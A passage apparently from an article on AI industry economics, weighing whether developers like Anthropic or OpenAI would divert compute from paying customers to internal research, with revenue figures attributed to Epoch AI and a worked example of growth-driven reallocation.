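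Keeping the customers and renting another $1 billion worth of chips would have been much cheaper. Taking compute from customers makes sense mainly when a developer can't rent more or can't wait for it. A developer could also take compute from free users first, since they bring in little money.

AI developers now have more revenue to lose by neglecting customers than they did then. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's deal with xAI needs revenue from customers unless investors are willing to cover its bills. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors already provide most of the money that AI developers spend. But many of them invest because they expect future revenue, which would look less likely if the developer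 turned customers away.

According to Epoch AI, the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have added about 25% to the compute that OpenAI itself used. OpenAI couldn't have moved those chips into research.

A developer might accept the losses if it believed a few months of faster research would put it permanently ahead. Dean expects a milder shift, in which the leading developer delays releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research. It still serves more customers than before, and its revenue reaches $140 billion that year.

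A fast-growing developer can shift its compute toward research without reducing existing customers' access. If it splits its chips equally between customers and research, triples its total in a year and gives every new chip to research, the customers' share falls from 50% to 17% and research compute grows fivefold. The developer gives up only the revenue that new customers would have brought, but at Anthropic's recent growth rate that could be tens of billions of dollars a year.
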